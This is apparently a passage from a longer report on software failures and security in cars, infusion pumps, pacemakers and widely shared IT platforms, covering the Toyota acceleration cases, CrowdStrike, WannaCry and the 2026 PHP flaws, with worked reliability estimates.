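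The other way was a software error in the main processor that the monitoring system missed. The team searched more than 280,000 lines of code with automated tools and models. With "the tools utilized during the course of this study," it found no defect that could cause the problem on its own. In a statement issued by the U.S. Department of Transportation, the project's lead engineer, Michael Kirsch, said NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction caused large unintended accelerations. Ray LaHood, the Secretary of Transportation, went further. "There is no electronic-based cause for unintended high-speed acceleration in Toyotas. Period," he said, as quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control*.

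An Oklahoma jury heard a different account in October 2013. Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry had sped out of control and crashed in 2007, injuring her and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied Toyota's code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single corrupted bit of memory could stop one of the program's tasks. That task calculated the throttle angle and ran several of the checks meant to catch a wrong one. If it stopped, the throttle could stay open with much of the protection gone. Philip Koopman, a software safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, testified that the design fell short of accepted safety practice.

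NASA's report lists error-correcting memory, which repairs flipped bits, among the throttle's protections, but Barr said the main processor in the 2005 Camry did not have it. If he was right, NASA had ruled out part of the danger by relying on a missing safeguard.

Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal. The jury found the company liable and awarded $3 million, and the two sides settled before jurors could consider punitive damages.

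The jury's verdict and the NASA study do not contradict each other. NASA did not find a fault with the tools it used, and its analysis relied on at least one disputed assumption. Barr showed that a fault was possible, but could not show that it had occurred in Bookout's car, because the contents of the memory had been lost. A civil jury only has to decide which account is more likely. Neither side could measure how often such a fault happens, if it happens at all.

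Testing would not have settled the question either. Owners reported unintended acceleration, from any cause, about once in 1.4 billion miles. A test car running day and night at 60 miles per hour would need more than 2,600 years to cover that distance.

The complaint data are the best evidence on frequency, and they make it hard to believe that software caused most of the incidents. They can't rule out a few software-caused incidents, because people report voluntarily and in waves. Pressing the wrong pedal explains some of the rest, but NASA could not estimate how many. It seems fair to conclude that the throttle was probably not at fault in the great majority of cases and that nobody can be sure about any single one.

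Putting a safety check in the same task as the thing it checks repeats the mistake of the Therac-25, and it is bad design even if it never hurts anyone.

NASA found no electrical path by which the Camry's throttle system could disable the brakes. In NHTSA's tests, a Camry moving at up to 30 miles per hour with the throttle well open still slowed adequately when the driver pressed the brake pedal hard, even after pumping had used up the power assistance. These tests don't guarantee the same result at highway speed. Still, the Camry's brakes were an independent layer of protection, unlike the Jeep's, because a message on the Jeep's bus could make its brake pedal useless.

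Checkoway and colleagues prepared an early version of their hacking paper for the National Academies committee that was studying unintended acceleration, according to the *FAQ* published by CAESS, the researchers' own center.

### Fewer computers, more updates

Carmakers are now replacing a car's dozens of control units with a few powerful central computers, which also run the AI driving systems in newer cars. This saves wiring and weight and makes the car much easier to update. But functions that used to run on separate units now share hardware, so one fault can affect several of them.

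Over-the-air updates let carmakers repair software faster, but they can spread faults just as quickly. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars in the United States because its Autopilot driver-assistance software did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the fix over the air, so owners did not have to visit a dealer or use a USB port. In October 2025 an over-the-air update caused some Jeep hybrids to lose power, in some cases while people were driving them. Stellantis, which Fiat Chrysler had become part of, withdrew the update and sent a correction over the air.

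Carmakers' servers have also become part of the attack surface. In January 2025 the researchers Sam Curry and Shubham Shah described how they had got into a website for Subaru employees. With little more than a license plate number, they could unlock a car, start it and see its location history. They could not steer or brake the cars, but the attack did not require studying the cars' chips. Subaru fixed the flaw within a day of learning about it.

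Later that year the security firm PCA Cyber Security published PerfektBlue, a set of flaws in Bluetooth software that Mercedes-Benz, Volkswagen and Skoda had bought from one supplier. An attacker nearby could take over the entertainment unit if the driver accepted a connection. The supplier had fixed the flaws in September 2024, but carmakers then had to deliver the fixes to their cars, and some cars were still waiting. As in the Jeep hack ten years earlier, the attacker got in through the entertainment unit, and which other systems they could reach depended on each maker's gateway.

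Governments outside the United States have since made security a condition of sale. Under UN Regulation 155, a carmaker must show that it manages the risk of attack over a vehicle's whole life, including in parts it buys from suppliers. Regulation 156 requires carmakers to protect software updates against tampering and check whether they affect safety. The European Union applied both regulations to new designs from July 2022 and to all new cars from July 2024. Porsche stopped selling its petrol-powered Macan in the EU rather than redesign the car's electronics to comply.

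The United States does not use the UN system and relies on voluntary guidance and NHTSA's power to order recalls. The Jeep case shows that this approach can work quickly, at least after a hack makes front-page news, but the recall came nine months after the first private warning.

The UN rules mostly govern how a company manages risk. They do not require the radio and the brakes to be on separate wires, or the driver to have a control that no computer can override. In most cars a steel shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, and hydraulic fluid connects the pedal to the brakes. Tesla's Cybertruck, on sale since late 2023, has no such shaft and depends on duplicate motors and sensors to keep the steering working.

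## Infusion pumps and pacemakers

An infusion pump feeds fluid or medicine into a patient's body at a set rate, and a pacemaker sends small electric pulses to a heart that beats too slowly. Both began as simple devices with few settings. Manufacturers later added computers and radio or network connections, and security researchers showed that an attacker could change a dose or a heart rhythm. No attacker is confirmed to have hurt a patient this way, but ordinary faults in the pumps, including software errors and confusing screens, have harmed many patients.

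### From a roller clamp to a drug library

The simplest way to put a drug into a vein is a bag on a pole. A nurse adjusts a clamp on the tube and counts the drops. With tubing that makes 20 drops per milliliter, giving a liter over eight hours takes about 42 drops a minute. A basic pump removes the need to count. In a common design, rollers squeeze the fluid along a flexible tube at a speed the nurse chooses. The FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010) describes a simpler pump, a stretched balloon that pushes the drug out as it shrinks.

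A basic pump delivers whatever rate someone enters, even a wrong one. Smart pumps have a drug library, a table of the lowest and highest acceptable rates for each drug in each type of ward. *Exploring the Current Landscape of Intravenous Infusion Practices and Errors (ECLIPSE)* explains that a nurse can override a soft limit after confirming the entry but cannot override a hard one. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF, 2003) gives two examples of entries that set off an alert, ten times the intended dose of morphine and 24 times the intended dose of the blood thinner heparin, which results from entering a day's dose as an hourly one. The pump also logs its alerts, so the hospital can see which mistakes its staff nearly made. By 2011, 68% of US hospitals used smart pumps.

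The first implanted pacemakers, from around 1960, sent pulses at a fixed rate whatever the heart was doing, and changing the rate generally required an operation. A modern pacemaker senses the heart's own beats and sends pulses only when needed, and a doctor can change its settings by radio. An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) does the same and can also deliver a strong shock to stop a dangerously fast rhythm.

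Reprogramming lets a manufacturer correct a fault without surgery. Abbott, which bought the pacemaker maker St. Jude Medical in 2017, describes an old fault that stopped 8 of about 143,000 defibrillators from sensing the heartbeat properly. The correction takes 10 to 20 seconds, and the device keeps working throughout. In an alert published by the Heart Rhythm Society, Abbott reported that a newer pacemaker had changed mode unintentionally in 17 of 12,000 patients, and that two more pacemakers had needed early replacement. No pacemaker with the new firmware, the software built into the device, has changed mode unintentionally.

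Radio also reduced the number of clinic visits. Reynolds, Jayaprasad and Francis (2006) noted in *Remote Monitoring of Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator* that most ICD patients at the time visited a clinic every three to six months. A transmitter in the patient's home can read the device and send the results to the clinic much more often. Frequent readings are especially useful when a lead, the wire between the device and the heart, starts to fail, because the electrical noise can look like a dangerous rhythm and trigger a shock. *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks* cites a study covering 4,457 patient-years in which doctors diagnosed 95% of lead failures before they caused complications.

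### Do smart pumps prevent medication errors?

Controlled studies have had trouble showing that pumps that reject dosing errors, such as a tenfold overdose, prevent harm. The pharmacy researcher Katja Taxis found four experimental studies, one of them in a simulated ward, and judged the evidence inconclusive. In a trial published in 2005, an intensive care team switched the pumps' alerts on and off in eight-week periods. The researchers found 219 medication errors in 744 admissions, and serious errors were no less common with the alerts on. Nurses used the software for only 75% of infusions while the alerts were on.

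Low use is only part of the explanation, because a drug library checks only whether a dose is plausible, and a wrong dose often is. Suppose the library allows 5 to 20 units an hour and the doctor has ordered 8. A nurse who types 80 gets an alert, but one who types 18 does not. Husch and colleagues, whose results the ECLIPSE paper summarizes, checked infusions across a hospital that used ordinary pumps. They found the wrong rate in 37 cases, or 8% of infusions, and the wrong drug in 14. They estimated that smart pumps working on their own would have prevented only one of these errors. A pump that could compare each entry with the prescription should catch more, but it would have to be connected to the hospital's prescribing system.

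Other studies are more favorable. *The Impact of Smart Pump Technology in the Healthcare System* cites work by Larsen and colleagues in which reported infusion errors fell by 70%, and a two-year intensive care study that credited smart pumps with preventing 1,136 errors. However, the number of reported errors depends on how willing staff are to report them, and counting alerts as prevented errors assumes that nobody would otherwise have noticed the mistake. Taxis objects that studies of this kind cannot show what would have happened without the pump.

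Schnock and colleagues (2018) measured errors before and after a safety program at hospitals that already had smart pumps. According to *Attributes of errors, facilitators, and barriers related to rate control*, wrong-rate errors fell from 5.1% of infusions to 2.2%. Most hospitals improved, but the result was not statistically significant. Failure to use the pump's drug library properly barely changed, from 11.7% to 11.4%.

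The most harmful errors are also too rare for studies of this size. *Implementation of Smart Infusion Pumps* reports that some observers found discrepancies in up to 60% of infusions, but at most 1.1% of the discrepancies in recent studies were potentially harmful. At those rates, a study of 1,000 infusions would find 600 discrepancies, about seven of them potentially harmful, which is too few to show whether a new pump had halved the number of harmful ones.

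Smart pumps probably prevent some very large overdoses but do little about the smaller errors that make up most of the total. Hospitals could improve on this by using the drug library more. *Monitoring smart infusion pumps in adult intensive care units*, published in 2026, still reports typical first-year use of 65% to 80%.

### Double zeros and missing alarms

From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps. More than 500 of the reports involved deaths, according to Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010). Manufacturers carried out 87 recalls in the same period, 14 of them Class I, which means there was a reasonable probability of serious harm or death.

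US healthcare facilities had an estimated two million pumps in 2006, or about one report a year for every 180 pumps and one reported death a year for every 20,000. These are not failure rates, because a report does not establish that the pump caused the harm, and many patients on pumps are already very ill. On the other hand, hospitals do not report every incident.

The FDA found problems across manufacturers and types of pump, and traced many of them to design. Software errors stopped some pumps from sounding an alarm when something went wrong and caused false alarms in others. One pump had "key bounce", in which a single press of a key sometimes registered as several, so 10 could become 100. Some screens did not make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms. A nurse who typed 154 for a 154-pound patient, on a pump that expected kilograms, would give 2.2 times the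 intended dose. Pumps also had physical problems, such as cracked housings, dead batteries and fires.

These figures cannot show whether computerized pumps were more dangerous than what they replaced, because nobody collected comparable reports on roller clamps. The FDA believed that pumps had reduced medication errors overall. A drug library might have caught the double zero if the result exceeded a limit. But the library is also part of the pump's software, so it is a weaker safeguard than the hardwired circuits that protected patients on the Therac-20.

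Before 2010 the FDA mostly dealt with pump faults one at a time, and it admitted that this had not been adequate. It proposed that makers submit more design information and test pumps where people would use them. It also offered to check makers' code with tools that find programming errors, and helped develop a free software model of a safe pump that makers could compare with their own.

### What attackers could do

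In 2008 Daniel Halperin and colleagues published an attack on an implantable defibrillator made by Medtronic. They recorded the radio signals between the device and a doctor's programming unit, worked out their format, and imitated the unit with a software-controlled radio. They could read patient data, switch off treatments, and trigger a test shock that can start a deadly heart rhythm. They did this in a laboratory from a few centimeters away, with no patient attached.

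Eleven years later, the FDA warned that the radio link in a range of Medtronic defibrillators had no encryption and no check on who was sending commands (Menon, 2026, *Cybersecurity breaches in medical devices*). Securing the link was difficult because encryption uses some battery power and emergency doctors must be able to access an unfamiliar patient's device, but eleven years was long enough to find a compromise.

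On July 31, 2015, the FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities of Hospira Symbiq Infusion System* warned that someone on a hospital's network could take control of a Symbiq pump and change the dose. The agency knew of no attack but strongly encouraged hospitals to stop using the pump. Hospira had already stopped making it for unrelated reasons, which must have made the advice easier to give. ICS-CERT's *Hospira Plum A+ and Symbiq Infusion Systems Vulnerabilities*, a US government advisory, credits the researcher Billy Rios with finding weaknesses in another Hospira pump similar to those in a third.

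Hospitals could disconnect the Symbiq from the network to keep attackers out while they waited for replacements. But the FDA cautioned that staff would then have to update the dose limits in each pump's drug library by hand, which takes a lot of work and can introduce errors.

In January 2025 the FDA and CISA warned about bedside patient monitors made by the Chinese company Contec, which some sellers offered under another name. The monitor's software sent patient data to a fixed internet address and could download and run files from it. CISA called this a back door. The security firm Claroty thought careless design more likely, because Contec told hospitals in its manual to assign that address to their own central server. The flaw was dangerous either way, and the FDA told people who relied on the remote functions to unplug the monitor and stop using it.

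Menon counted 18 FDA cybersecurity alerts about medical devices between June 2013 and January 2025, with no reported injuries or deaths. The list omits the Symbiq warning, so there were at least 19. The record may be incomplete, because an attack on one patient could be mistaken for illness or a faulty device. Still, as with cars, the lack of known attacks is not surprising, because criminals have little to gain from such attacks.

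### Should a patient accept the update?

In August 2016 Muddy Waters, an investment firm that had bet that St. Jude's share price would fall, published a report claiming that attackers could reach the company's heart devices through their home transmitters. The FDA confirmed that there were weaknesses. St. Jude sent a software patch to nearly all active transmitters over the network, but correcting the pacemakers themselves was harder.

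CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears* reprints the FDA's August 2017 notice about a firmware update for 465,000 pacemakers in the United States. An updated pacemaker accepts communication only from equipment that can show it is authorized. Installation requires a clinic visit and takes about three minutes, during which the pacemaker runs in a backup mode at 67 beats per minute. Based on earlier updates, Abbott expected 0.161% of devices to reload the old firmware, 0.023% to lose their settings and 0.003% to stop working completely. The FDA advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution.

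Two years later Abbott's *Clinical Update* (2019) gave results for about 406,000 updates to pacemakers and ICDs:

| Complication | Share of updates | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Discomfort from backup pacing | 0.020% | 81 |
| Minor harm, such as dizziness | 0.007% | 28 |
| Further surgery | 0.004% | 16 |
| Major harm, such as fainting | 0.0002% | 1 |

The reported chance of surgery or major harm was 0.0042%, about 1 in 24,000. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because Abbott sold the devices and depended on doctors to report problems.

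Nobody has measured the risk of an attack, but we can calculate how large it would have to be to justify the update. Let *q* be the chance that, without the update, an attacker kills the patient during the device's remaining life. Suppose that a death is *k* times as bad as the harm from a failed update. Updating is the better choice if *q* × *k* is greater than 0.0042%. If *k* is 100, the break-even value of *q* is about 1 in 2.4 million. Across all 465,000 patients, the update would cause about 20 operations or serious injuries, and with *k* at 100 it would be worthwhile if it had at least a one-in-five chance of preventing one death.

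The absence of known attacks does not show whether *q* is above or below that value. Zero attacks among 465,000 patients is statistically compatible with a risk of up to about 1 in 155,000, which is 15 times the break-even value. Past frequency is also a poor guide to future attacks, because one published tool could suddenly change the risk.

Whether an update is worth the risk also depends on the patient. A failed update is more dangerous for someone whose heart cannot beat adequately without pacing, and the FDA suggested updating these patients' pacemakers where staff could provide temporary pacing. Someone whose pacemaker is nearly due for replacement benefits less from an update, because the new one comes with the corrected software. A few people face a much higher risk of attack than most. While Dick Cheney was US vice president, his doctor had the wireless function of his defibrillator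 turned off for fear of assassination.

Leaving the old firmware in place also carried a risk. *Without appropriate technical updates, patients are at risk of inappropriate shocks* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022) describes a woman whose ICD shocked her twice without warning. Her transmitter had the security patch, but her ICD still had the old firmware. The radio link between them dropped and reconnected several times in a short period. The ICD registered this as a possible attack and went into backup mode, in which it shocks any rhythm above 146 beats per minute. Atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm that had taken her heart rate above 150 in the past, probably triggered the shocks. Hers was the first reported case, but almost three quarters of the affected ICDs had the same combination of new transmitter software and old firmware.

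The American Hospital Association (2018) reported that the ICD update also reduced the risk from batteries that drained too quickly, by making the device vibrate as a warning. Patients would benefit from this even if no one attacked their device, so the case for updating an ICD is fairly strong. The case is weaker for pacemakers, but updating had so little downside that doing it at the next routine visit was sensible for most patients.

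Abbott estimated in September 2019 that only about 25% of its active devices had received the update. Stephanie Domas, a medical security engineer quoted in Fox Business' *Hacking Is a Risk for Pacemakers. So Is the Fix*, said doctors had not faced this kind of decision before. The article adds that most doctors have less experience judging cybersecurity risks than medical ones.

Patients may also react strongly to an uncertain risk. Thompson, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Clinical Risk*, asked 2,666 Americans to imagine choosing between an internet-connected pacemaker and an unconnected one that offered less monitoring. Overall, 66% chose the connected one. The share was 69.3% among people who read that the chance of a hack was low, and 59.8% among those who read that experts were unsure. It was also lower when the hack could cause physical injury (59.9%) than when it could only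 expose data (74.5%). These were hypothetical choices, and only 6% of participants had a medical device. Still, doctors could honestly say only that the risk of a hack was uncertain for Abbott's pacemakers, and saying so could easily have made the danger sound larger than it was.

### Devices that outlast their software

A pacemaker can stay in a patient's chest for ten years, and hospitals often keep pumps and monitors that long. Suppose a manufacturer starts designing a device around an operating system that will get security updates for ten more years. If the manufacturer spends three years designing the device and five years selling it, and hospitals use each one for ten years, the last device sold will run for eight years without updates. Moving it to a newer operating system means testing the whole device again, and its hardware may be too old to run it.

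Sometimes the outdated software is a component inside another product. In 2019 the FDA warned about 11 flaws in IPnet, networking software that many medical devices contain. Some of those devices were still in use after IPnet's original supplier had stopped supporting it. A manufacturer that does not know which components its suppliers used cannot tell whether such a warning applies to its products. Other devices cannot be fixed with an update. This was true of the Medtronic MiniMed insulin pumps that the FDA warned about that year, so the company recalled 11 models. Patients waiting for a replacement had to keep the pump with them and avoid sharing its serial number.

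Congress responded in December 2022 with section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on March 29, 2023, according to the FDA's *Cybersecurity* page. The section covers devices that contain software and can connect to the internet. A company that wants to sell a new one must give the FDA a plan for finding and correcting security flaws after the sale, and must make updates available, urgently for the most dangerous flaws. It must also list the device's software components, including those from other companies, which addresses the IPnet problem. The FDA published final guidance on what to submit on June 27, 2025.

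The law does little about equipment that hospitals already own. It applies when a company asks the FDA to clear a new or substantially changed device, so a pump cleared in 2015 can stay in service for as long as it works. Hospitals must also pay to replace old equipment themselves. When a manufacturer supplies an update, a doctor or technician still has to install it. Two years after the first pacemaker update, three quarters of Abbott's devices had not been updated.

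## CrowdStrike and WannaCry: one flaw in many machines

A faulty infusion pump endangers the patient attached to it, but a fault in software that most of a hospital's computers share can cut off records, scans and lab results in one morning, and can disrupt other hospitals, airlines and banks the same day. This happened in May 2017, when malware called WannaCry spread through Windows computers that had missed an update, and again in July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update.

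Both were common-cause failures, like the one that threatened the three identical processors at Petro Rabigh. Engineers have a simple way to estimate how much protection a shared flaw removes.

### The beta factor

Suppose a plant has two protective devices, and each fails once in every 1,000 times the plant needs it. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million times.

Real devices are seldom independent. The same technician may set both of them wrongly, or the same cold night may freeze both sensors. The beta factor, written β, is the share of one device's failures that disable the other device too. If *p* is the chance that a single device fails when needed, then:

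P(both fail) = β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

The first term is the probability of a shared failure, and the second is the probability that two separate failures coincide. If a tenth of failures are shared, the first term is 0.0001 and the second is 0.00000081. The devices therefore fail together about once in 10,000 times, a hundred times as often as they would if their failures were independent.

Almost all of that risk comes from the first term. In this simple model, a third identical device barely helps, because a shared failure disables all three. The two terms are equal when β is about 0.001, so if just one failure in a thousand is shared, the risk is roughly double what it would be if all failures were independent.

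The nuclear industry led the early work on common cause failures. The university lecture slides *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, by Rausand and Lundteigen, date the first guideline on modeling them to the US Reactor Safety Study of 1975. The beta-factor model became the usual method because the safety standard IEC 61508 includes it, according to a literature review co-written by Punnekkat of Mälardalen University.

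Choosing β is the hard part. In *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) derived values from operating experience in the Norwegian oil and gas industry. They reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six facilities. Their values were higher than those in many existing data sources, so plants that relied on the older values may have had less protection than they calculated.

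Maintenance records for valves and sensors are little help with software. Copies of one program share its errors, so β, the fraction of failures that have a shared cause, is close to 1 for programming errors.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 19, 2024

CrowdStrike's Falcon program monitors a computer for signs of intrusion. Part of it runs in the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect every program that starts and block malware. Windows can close an ordinary program that makes a serious error, but a serious error in kernel code crashes the whole machine.

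CrowdStrike sends new detection rules to Falcon as data files to respond to new attacks without changing the program. Falcon goes through Microsoft's certification tests with the then-current rule files, but CrowdStrike keeps sending new ones afterwards, so the installed system soon differs from the tested one. US nuclear guidance does not accept such a difference in a system whose safety case depends on testing.

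CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains how one of these files crashed the machines:

1. In February 2024 the company added a type of rule to detect attacks that misuse named pipes, a Windows channel through which programs exchange data. The definition listed 21 inputs, but the code supplied only 20.
2. In every test, the rule for the 21st input was a wildcard, which matches anything, so Falcon never had to read that input. The first rules that CrowdStrike sent to customers had the same wildcard and caused no trouble.
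3. On July 19 CrowdStrike sent out two more rules, and one of them required a particular value in the 21st input. The company's checking software passed it, because that software also assumed there were 21 inputs.
4. The next time Windows reported activity on a named pipe, Falcon looked for the 21st entry in a list of 20. It treated the data just past the end of the list as a memory address and tried to read from there. The address was invalid, and Windows crashed.

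Falcon's driver loads early in startup so that malware cannot load before it. A machine that restarted therefore loaded the faulty file and crashed again, usually before it could download a correction. Technicians had to repair affected computers one at a time.

A check that the list was long enough would have prevented the crash, and CrowdStrike added one six days later. So many machines crashed because the company sent the file to all of them at once. They failed almost immediately after receiving it, so if CrowdStrike had started with 1% of the machines and waited an hour, about 85,000 would have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company now releases new rules in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them.

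Microsoft's figure of 8.5 million affected devices was less than 1% of all Windows devices (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1%*). The damage was out of proportion to that share because, according to Microsoft, CrowdStrike's customers run many critical services (Computer Weekly, *CrowdStrike update snafu affected 8.5 million Windows devices*). Machines running Linux or macOS did not use the file and kept working (CrowdStrike, *Technical Details*), so organizations with a mixture of systems kept part of their service.

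### The effect on US hospitals

The best measurements come from a team at the University of California, San Diego, that was already scanning hospital networks from outside to detect ransomware. In *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025) compared the day of the update with the two weeks before and after it. They found disruptions at 759 (34%) of the 2,232 hospitals for which they had data.

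The researchers examined 1,098 services that had stopped responding and classified 239 as directly involved in patient care. These included systems for viewing patient records and scans, and some for fetal monitoring. They judged most of the others less relevant, such as donation pages, or could not identify them. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58% came back within six hours, but 8% took more than 48.

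The study covered only hospitals that use Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records, and the researchers could not see what was happening on the wards. A service that stopped answering outside requests may still have worked inside the hospital. A few of the failures would have happened anyway, but probably not many. The connections that outside software uses to read Epic records failed 128 times that day, compared with an average of six a day beforehand.

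The researchers did not measure harm to patients, so their figures show how many hospitals one company's mistake affected but not whether anyone died because of it.

### WannaCry in English hospitals

WannaCry was ransomware, malware that locks a computer and demands payment to release it. It began spreading on May 12, 2017 and infected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, measured WannaCry's effect on the National Health Service (NHS) in England in *Investigation* (2017).

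WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals and other services. It locked devices at 34 of them. The other 46 reported disruption, in many cases because they had shut down email and other systems as a precaution. The attack also infected 595 family doctors' practices. NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated the total at 19,494, based on the usual ratio of follow-up appointments to first ones.

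Most infected hospitals that provide emergency care kept treating urgent patients through the weekend, but five had to send some of them elsewhere. They could do so because other hospitals were still working. On the evening of the attack, a security researcher activated a kill switch in the malware, which stopped it from locking more devices. Without the kill switch, the damage would probably have been greater.

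Every infected NHS organization had Windows computers that were missing updates or too old for Microsoft to support. Most of the infected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have protected them just by installing an update. The NHS's technology agency had sent urgent alerts about the update in March and April. But it had no power to make a trust act, and the health department had no formal way to check whether trusts had followed the advice. The agency had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

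The share of English trusts that WannaCry disrupted was also 34%, but the two percentages measure different things, so they don't show which event was worse for patients.

### Davis-Besse's analogue backup

On January 25, 2003, a worm called Slammer got into the network of the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Slammer exploited a flaw in Microsoft's database software and sent copies of itself to random addresses as fast as it could. The traffic overloaded the plant's network until its computers could no longer communicate.

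According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *NRC Information Notice 2003-14* (2003), the operators lost their Safety Parameter Display System for 4 hours and 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours and 9 minutes. Operators use these systems to follow pressure and temperature during an accident, although CBS News reported that regulators do not formally class them as safety equipment. The worm did not affect the systems that control and protect the reactor.

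The company's firewall blocked the kind of traffic that Slammer used, but the worm came in through a leased line that a consultant had connected behind the firewall, much as the attackers in 2026 reached water controllers through modems that some utilities had forgotten. Microsoft had released a patch six months earlier, but the engineers who maintained the plant's computers did not know about it.

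According to *US warns nuke plants of worm threat* (Poulsen, 2003), the plant's second, analogue safety display kept working. The beta factor for the two displays might include failures caused by a fire or a power cut, but not by a worm, because the analogue instruments had no software to infect. US rules also require safety-related systems to be isolated from other systems or able only to send data to them (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 2003, *NRC Issues Information Notice*). This requirement kept the worm away from the protection system.

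It was an easy test, though. The reactor had been shut down for almost a year because workers had found a hole in the steel lid of its pressure vessel. If it had been running, the operators would have had to rely on the analogue display for nearly five hours, and misreading it would have been more dangerous.

### Patching fast or patching carefully

An organization that installs an update at once risks a crash, and one that waits leaves a known flaw open to attackers. But in these cases there was time to test first. A trust that received the NHS alert in March 2017 could have tested the Windows update for a month and still installed it before WannaCry arrived. Davis-Besse had half a year to do the same. CrowdStrike wanted to get its detection rules out quickly, but delaying them by an hour for most customers would have revealed the fault.

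In October 2026 website owners had much less time. PHP, the programming language behind more than 70% of websites by some estimates, had two critical flaws that let outsiders run their own code on a server. *Black October* (Scribner, 2026) reported that OpenAI's technology had discovered them. News of the flaws came out on October 20, a day before the corrections. Governments and companies took websites offline in the meantime, and the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic spying agency, urged owners to disconnect any system without the correction, according to *PHP servers face two 9.2-rated flaws that let attackers run code* (Rijo, 2026).

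An update also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Greig (2026), in *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, reported that AI lets most attackers produce a working attack in under an hour. An organization that spends a week testing the update may be exposed for nearly all of that week.

On November 17 the NSA's internal network for classified communications went down, and the disruption lasted three days. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, blamed the patching that followed the PHP alert, saying it had caused some systems "to not come back up when you patch them as expected" (Matishak 2026, *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions*). The NSA described the work as scheduled routine maintenance. During the outage, Matishak (2026), in *NSA continues response to interruptions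 in classified internal network*, wrote that nobody had established whether AI had found the flaw. If the agency was fixing the October flaws, as Clayton's account implies, then AI had found them.

The outage is good evidence that patching can break things, but weaker evidence that haste was to blame. It came 27 days after the PHP corrections, a long time by the standards of that emergency. Clayton gave Congress another explanation, that networks combine equipment from different decades, which makes upgrades difficult (Matishak, 2026, *Trump administration officials size-up a bad stretch for tech*). He also said that the rate of patching was increasing. Even if each update is as safe as before, more updates will cause more outages.

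Whether to install an update at once or test it first depends on how exposed the system is. Suppose an update has a 1% chance of causing an outage if installed at once and a 0.2% chance after a week of testing, and that a break-in would do ten times as much damage as an outage. Waiting is better only if the chance of a break-in during that week is below 0.08%. The chance is far higher than that for a public website with a famous flaw, but it may well be lower for an isolated network, because an attacker would first need another way in.

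Testing also misses some faults, however long it lasts. On November 11, 2026, an outage interrupted Microsoft's email and office services around the world. Microsoft traced the outage partly to a "latent defect" in a network fix it had begun installing over the summer, according to Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes*. Microsoft said that AI had not caused the outage. Releasing an update in stages protects against faults that appear within hours, like CrowdStrike's, but protects much less against faults that stay hidden for months.

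Owners can sometimes gain time by blocking access to the flaw instead. The National Audit Office found that properly managed firewalls would have protected NHS organizations from WannaCry whether or not they had installed the update. Disconnecting a website also blocks access but takes the service offline, which is much more tolerable for a marketing page than for hospital records.

### When sharing a platform is worth it

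Many of these organizations had good reasons to use the same software as everyone else. A popular product has a large staff maintaining it and many users who report faults, and one correction can protect all of them. Jardim, a researcher at the security firm Detectify, told Greig that for owners who knew where all their PHP was running, the emergency meant "an afternoon of updates". If every website had its own programming language, each language would have its own flaws and perhaps nobody looking for them. The Therac-25's software, which one programmer wrote for eleven machines, shows the risk of custom code.

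But popularity alone does not deliver this benefit. About half of all PHP websites run versions older than 8.2, according to Jardim, and the PHP project issued no fixes for those. Their owners run software with the shared flaw unpatched, as did the English trusts that ignored the alerts.

Attackers also target popular products because one method works on every copy. Even a product that rarely fails can be a bad choice for a backup. Suppose a popular product fails one time in 10,000, but half of those failures would also disable a second copy. Suppose also that two obscure products from different makers each fail one time in 1,000, but share only 1% of their failures. Two copies of the popular product would then fail together about one time in 20,000, while the two obscure products would fail together about one time in 100,000.

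| Arrangement | One device fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|
| Two copies of the popular product | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 20,000 |
| Two different obscure products | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 91,000 |

The popular product is ten times better for a single machine but four to five times worse for a machine and its backup. Using two products costs more because staff have to learn and update both. Airliner makers accept a similar cost when they pay for independently written software.

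The same reasoning applies to hospitals that rely on each other. If a hundred hospitals each have their own system, and each system fails once in fifty years, about two hospitals a year will have an outage, and their neighbors can usually take the patients. If they share one system that fails once in a hundred years, there are half as many outages on average, but all hundred hospitals go down on the same day. Most patients are better off with the shared system in most years, but on the day it fails, none of the other hospitals can take them. Companies make the same tradeoff when they build many products on one general AI model, called a base model.

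For ordinary office work, the benefits of sharing software are usually larger, because an outage is a nuisance but an unpatched flaw is a constant danger. The shared flaw matters more when people depend on a machine for their safety, or on a second machine to take over if the first fails. A hospital can reasonably run its workstations on Windows and let them update automatically in stages, but it should also keep a recent copy of its patients' medication lists that stays available if Windows or the workstations' security software fails, even if that means a printout on each ward.

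## Fly-by-wire airliners: a replacement with independent backups

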